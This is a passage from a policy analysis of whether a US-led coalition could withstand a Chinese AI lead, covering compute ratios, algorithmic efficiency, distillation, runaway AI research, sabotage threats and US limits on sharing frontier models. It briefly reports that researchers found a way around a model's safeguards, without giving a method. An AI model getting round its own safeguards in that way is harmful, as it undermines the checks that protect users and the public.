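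GTPO proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments would still control the response. It also recommends that the EU share the losses of countries under pressure. The Commission plans to present a solidarity mechanism this month. The reform seems sensible, because calling something coercion carries little risk and could serve as a warning. But it might also make governments more nervous about a process they could no longer stop at the first step. Even with these changes, the law would not have helped Japan, because it protects only EU members.

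### A trading bloc among allies

A bloc would work more slowly, by removing the dependence that China exploits. In February 2026, US Vice President JD Vance called for a "trading bloc among allies and partners" at a meeting on critical minerals that brought 54 countries to Washington. Doshi takes this as evidence that even the Trump administration needs allied scale.

One idea under discussion is a minimum price. Suppose a new Australian mine needs $100 a kilogram to cover its costs, and Chinese producers sell the same metal for $60. The mine will close unless its customers have to pay at least $100 for imports as well. But if South Korea stays out, its manufacturers can buy at $60 and undercut competitors in Japan. Every large manufacturing country therefore has to join, but each would be tempted to wait.

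So far Washington has mostly made separate agreements and invested at home. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to mining, processing and magnet production, and dozens of minerals agreements with other countries. A true bloc would have to offer its members better terms than China gets, which is hard to reconcile with American tariffs on those members. It would also take a long time to have much effect. Japan began reducing its reliance on Chinese rare earths in 2010 and has tried harder than any other country, but it still buys about 60 percent of its supply from China.

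## Could the coalition absorb a Chinese AI lead?

To absorb a Chinese AI lead, the coalition would have to remain able to refuse Chinese demands until it caught up. Members need decades to replace Chinese minerals but might match a better Chinese AI model within months, because software is much easier to copy than a refinery.

How hard it would be for the coalition to absorb a Chinese AI lead depends on the kind of lead. China's best models might be a few months better than any American one. Chinese factories, offices and armed forces might make better use of AI for years. Or Chinese AI might speed up Chinese AI research so much that the lead kept growing. None of this has happened yet.

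### A lead of months in models

If Chinese developers found better algorithms, they could train an equally good model with less compute, but American developers could make up the difference with more chips. The longest lead that extra chips could offset depends on yearly efficiency growth, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls in a year.

Suppose efficiency grows g-fold each year. Algorithms that are t years ahead then need gᵗ times less compute. A rival with C times as much compute can keep up as long as gᵗ is no larger than C, so the longest lead it can offset is

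t = ln C / ln g.

The United States has received 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, so C is 7.2. If efficiency triples each year, t is 1.97/1.10 = 1.8 years, or about 22 months. If it grows tenfold each year, t is 1.97/2.30 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months. Faster algorithmic progress makes each month of lead worth more, so extra chips can make up for fewer months. The formula assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their best model, that compute can fully replace better algorithms, and that neither side copies the other.

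Researchers know little about the value of g. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts it between 2 and 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and gets the highest figure of the three.

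| Yearly efficiency growth | Basis | Lead that 7.2 times the compute offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end for Epoch AI and the Safety Report | 34 months |
| 3 times | A common older assumption | 22 months |
| 6 times | High end for the Safety Report | 13 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10 months |
| 50 times | High end for Epoch AI | 6 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 6 months |

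The current American lead offers a rough check. If both countries had equally good algorithms, China's shortage of compute would put its models 22 months behind with threefold growth in efficiency and 10 months behind with tenfold growth. Most estimates of the actual gap run from three to eight months. Either efficiency grows quickly, or Chinese firms make up for much of their shortage by copying and good engineering, so 22 months looks too long and ten months or less is a better guide.

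Algorithmic advances may help the side with more chips most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In Epoch AI's account of the experiment, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If other advances also help more at large scale, a Chinese discovery would produce greater gains in American data centres than in Chinese ones, once American developers had learned it. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extends their trend across five orders of magnitude.

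The other members' chips hardly change the result because the formula uses the logarithm of C. If the coalition has 90 percent of world compute, the top of the range, the offset at tenfold growth rises only from 10 months to about 11.5 months.

### Divided ownership

No single developer can use all of America's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, all American, probably used less than half of it combined. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image and video tools, and smaller language models.

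If Beijing put all the compute in China, about 10 percent of the world total, into one national project, C would be between 1 and 1.5 against OpenAI alone. At tenfold growth, OpenAI's advantage would offset a Chinese lead of two months at most. If the five developers pooled all the compute they use, C would be just under 5, and they could offset a lead of about eight months.

A Chinese project of that kind would be very expensive because the country's AI companies would have to stop serving their customers. For now, Chinese compute is also divided. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

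American compute is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach 40 percent within two and a half years. In an emergency, a president could direct more chips to one project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, but combining rival companies' engineers and software would be much harder.

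### How a lead leaks away

Leads in AI have been short because rivals learn from the leader. Researchers publish their methods, talk to one another and change jobs. Some companies release their models' weights, customers can train their own models on the leader's answers, and spies can steal what the leader keeps secret.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle that has repeated in three eras of language models: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era begins with one laboratory making an advance, which others then reproduce to close the gap. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

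Just knowing that something can be done sometimes helps others do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with much less compute. But even if a follower learned the full training method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and in practice it also needs time to find out what works.

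Distillation probably helps followers most. Engineers have transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models by training them on about four billion tokens (word fragments) of its output. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller copies lose more ability. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition, a copy of similar size solved 72.6 percent, and one about a twentieth of that size solved 28.9 percent. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller, but that all the methods together probably cannot close it.

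If China led, the coalition would be behind but would have more compute. It could run the experiments and large training runs that Chinese firms struggle to find enough compute for, so it should catch up faster than they have.

The coalition's ability to absorb a Chinese lead depends on continued access to Chinese research and models. Chinese laboratories have already begun to keep their best models proprietary. Beijing could also forbid researchers to publish, restrict their travel, and reserve the strongest model for ministries and the army, which would leave rivals no outputs to train on. Coalition companies might also hesitate to train on Chinese models' outputs, since the US government treats the same practice as an offence. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recently accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models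 by a wide margin*.

Espionage would then matter most. Stealing the weights would give the coalition the whole model at once, but not the knowledge needed to build the next one. Relying on espionage would be unwise, because a government cannot know in advance whether its spies will succeed.

### A lasting lead in using AI

China could also lead in how widely it uses AI, and it is already well ahead in industrial robots. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts more than two million of them in Chinese factories in 2024, over five times the number in American factories. The comparison leaves out Japan, South Korea and Germany, which also use many robots for the size of their workforces.

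Surveys do not clearly show whether China or the United States uses AI more. In 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations told the software company SAS that they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, though a slightly larger share of the American ones had fully built it into their work. In March 2025, McKinsey found that 56 percent of businesses in Greater China and 57 percent in North America used AI. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. The three surveys measure different things, and all are at least a year old. American firms also rent far more cloud computing than Chinese firms, which makes new software easier to install.

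The coalition's main asset against a lead of this kind is the size of its economy, which would buy time. If China's economy is R times smaller than the coalition's and grows faster by a constant gap d, it catches up after

t = ln R / d

years. For R = 2 and a gap of 5 percentage points, that is 0.69/0.05, or about 14 years. With a gap of 20 points it is 3.5 years.

| Size relative to China | Gap of 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
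|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (illustration) | 14 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| 2.26 times (coalition at PPP) | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3.36 times (coalition at market exchange rates) | 24 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 1.53 times (coalition without the United States, at PPP) | 9 years | 4 years | 2 years |

A gap of 5 points in growth rates has precedents, such as the 2000s, when China outgrew the rich countries by more than that. No large economy has ever sustained a gap of 20 points, and China could do so only if AI and robots took over most work there while the coalition made no such progress.

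Assuming that the coalition never learns is also too pessimistic. If it adopted each Chinese improvement three years late, China would grow faster for three years, and then both would grow at the same rate. With a growth gap of 5 points, Chinese output at PPP would rise from 44 to 51 percent of the coalition's. With a gap of 20 points, it would reach 81 percent. Adopting AI quickly would therefore help the coalition more than starting with a slightly larger economy.

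Economic size gives less protection against a lead in military uses of AI. A navy with better target recognition or cheaper autonomous drones could gain an advantage long before AI changed the economic growth rate. The coalition could respond with Japanese and South Korean factories and its larger defence budgets, but only if its forces could put new systems into service quickly. The slow progress of the AUKUS technology trials gives reason to doubt that they could.

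### A lead that speeds up AI research

A lead would be most dangerous if it grew by itself. AI already helps to write the software behind new AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, human researchers become the bottleneck on the tasks that only they can do, while if only capability improves,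 the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

In the model, progress accelerates without limit only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research adds when many researchers work in parallel. Better technology raises efficiency at a rate η and shrinks the share of human-only tasks at a rate μ. The last term, σ, measures how easily one research task can replace another.

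From recent data, Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability ratio at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Runaway progress occurred in 49 percent of simulations. Efficiency growth, the same uncertain number as in the first calculation, mattered most. Runaway progress occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Fast efficiency growth would therefore hurt the coalition both by making runaway progress more likely and by shortening the lead that its compute could offset.

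The number of chips does not appear in either condition, so the coalition's larger stock would not prevent runaway progress in China, though it would affect who moves faster. Suppose Chinese AI did three times as much research per chip as American AI. With 10 percent of the world's compute against 72 percent for the United States, China would have 3 × 10 = 30 units of automated research against 72, and the United States could still regain the lead. China would pull away once its AI did more than 7.2 times as much research per chip. It could pull away sooner if its AI could do research tasks that American AI could not, because extra chips would not help with those tasks.

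Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that developers need for experiments and for training new models. Including it would favour the United States. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide their work and combine the results. That could delay runaway progress even after AI had taken over all the research.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

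Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to current AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). On this view, the first country to automate AI research turns a lead of months into one worth years or decades of ordinary progress. It then uses its AI systems to design weapons, break into networks and disarm its rivals before they can respond. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

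Sceptics reply that new technology spreads slowly even inside the country that invents it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and safety rules change slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) finds that in past industrial revolutions, the countries that spread a general technology most widely gained more than those that invented it. These arguments are strong for factories, ships and missiles, which take time to build, but weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use new software the same day.

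Nuclear weapons also limit what China could do with an AI lead. To disarm the United States, China would have to find and destroy its missile submarines, silos and bombers almost simultaneously, or disable the systems that command them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that even very advanced AI would struggle to do this reliably. Britain, France and India have their own nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Germany rely on an American promise to defend them, and an ally that doubts the promise might give in to China without a fight. Nuclear deterrence also does little against trade pressure or a long series of small network intrusions, which are more likely than an attempt to disarm a nuclear power.

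A country that is falling behind might try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that any state making a bid for AI dominance will face sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter every state from trying. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that data centres are vulnerable. Researchers can also use satellite images to track the construction of large Chinese data centres.

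Sabotage would require the coalition to know when a Chinese project was about to become dangerous, and progress in software is hard to see from outside. An attack on Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. China could also strike back at American data centres, which are far more numerous and hold most of the coalition's compute. The threat of sabotage might make Beijing more careful, but regular sabotage would be a bad plan.

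A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to be decisive on its own. It would be much more dangerous if AI research were accelerating sharply and China had enough chips to use the advantage. Tadepalli's 49 percent covers only whether runaway software progress is possible, not which country would be ahead, so it is not the probability of this scenario.

### What smaller powers do in published scenarios

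Most published scenarios assume the United States stays ahead, so they are better evidence of how allies would react to depending on it than to a Chinese lead. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, America's allies are outraged to discover that Washington has shown them only outdated models. European governments then call for a halt to development, and India and China join them.

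Europe 2031 suggests that Europe could avoid this position by holding a meaningful share of the world's compute, which it argues would make foreign governments and companies hesitate to cut the continent off. Its more ambitious path would eventually bring Europe's share of compute near its share of world GDP, which the forecast puts at about 25 percent. This would give Europe some bargaining power, but most of its compute would still use American chips, and large data centres would not make up for the lack of a leading model.

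If China had the better model, smaller powers could stay with the American one, buy the Chinese one, use both or build their own. Using both would appeal to many governments, since hospitals and tax offices have little reason to refuse a cheaper and better service, but it would also make defying Beijing harder later. Their choice would depend partly on how reliable access to American models looked, and recent experience gives them reason to doubt it.

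### Whether Washington would share its best models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which might have helped attackers. Anthropic considered the flaw minor, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

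Allies received no better treatment than anyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At their summit in France, G7 leaders discussed giving a few "trusted partners" access, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

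Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after less than three weeks, but the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). During the ban, the EU had signed the Pax Silica declaration, which includes a promise to seek wider access to AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

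Access has since improved unevenly. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test the successor model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In October the Trump administration dropped a request that American developers withhold unreleased models from the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration has still not published its rules for approving new models. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the rules may or may not allow companies to share models with foreign governments.

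A domestic data centre would not solve the problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability, because a model on local servers falls behind without regular updates from its owner. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. An agreement could require notice before any cut-off. It could also place a working copy of the best model in an allied country, where it would remain useful for some months. Washington would worry that Chinese spies could steal the copy, and every additional site would make theft easier.

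A Chinese lead would give Washington reasons both to share more and to share less. It might share more because American companies would be losing customers to a better product and the government would need allied data centres, money and engineers to catch up. But officials might keep the strongest models at home to prevent theft or to save scarce compute for American research. The events of June suggest that security officials would prevail in the first weeks of a crisis, when allies would be deciding how to answer Chinese demands. Most members could probably count on good American models in normal times but have no guarantee of getting the best ones in an emergency.

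### Which departures would be fatal

A member's departure counts as fatal if the remaining members could no longer refuse Chinese demands or catch up with a Chinese AI lead. The table gives each member's share of the coalition's defence spending and of its economic output at market exchange rates. Both totals exclude Taiwan.

| Who leaves | Money | Compute | Chips | Force | Fatal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
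| India | 6% (19% at PPP) | Very little | Almost nothing | 5%, and pressure on China's land border | No |
| Europe | 37% | About 5% of the world total | ASML's machines | 32%, mostly for use against Russia | After several years |
| South Korea | 3% | Very little | Two of the three main HBM suppliers | 3%, plus shipyards and arms factories | Possibly, while memory is scarce |
| The Netherlands | Little | Little | All EUV and nearly all immersion DUV machines | Little | After several years, or sooner if it sells EUV machines to China |
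| Taiwan | Outside the total | Very little | Over 90% of leading-edge chips, nearly all advanced packaging | Outside the total | If China gains working factories and can supply them |
| United States | 45% | 72% of the world total | The leading chip designers and design software | 55%, most of the nuclear weapons and nearly all defence guarantees | Yes |

India's departure would do little damage to the coalition's AI, but Beijing could present the loss of the largest democracy as proof that the coalition was failing.

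Europe's compute is worth less than half a month of algorithmic lead at tenfold efficiency growth. Its money and ASML's machines matter far more. The Netherlands alone could do almost as much damage to chip production as the whole of Europe. But a halt in Dutch exports would take effect slowly, so the coalition would have some time to bring Europe back or find other suppliers.

South Korea and the Netherlands would hurt the coalition more by supplying China than by only leaving it. Korean HBM could raise Huawei's output within months while American production fell. Dutch EUV machines would take longer to help, because SMIC would have to learn to use them, but they could save China a decade or more of development.

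The loss of Taiwan would stop production of most new AI chips, but existing ones would keep running, which would give the coalition some time. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the total was likely to triple in 2026. If production in Taiwan stopped now, the United States would have around 43 million and China about 6 million. By a rough calculation, China would not catch up with the United States before 2031, even if Huawei doubled its output every year, to about 14 million in 2030. Many of the older American chips would have failed by then, so the coalition would have less time than this suggests. A captured factory would help China only if China could keep the machines running without Dutch, Japanese and American parts and software.

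Without the United States, the other members would have at most 1.8 times as much compute as China. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, that would offset an algorithmic lead of no more than three months. They would also lose the coalition's best models. Their combined economy would still be larger than China's, and they would keep Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. With Taiwan's factories, they could eventually build a large AI industry of their own, but they would have to replace American chip designs, design software and military protection while China was already ahead.
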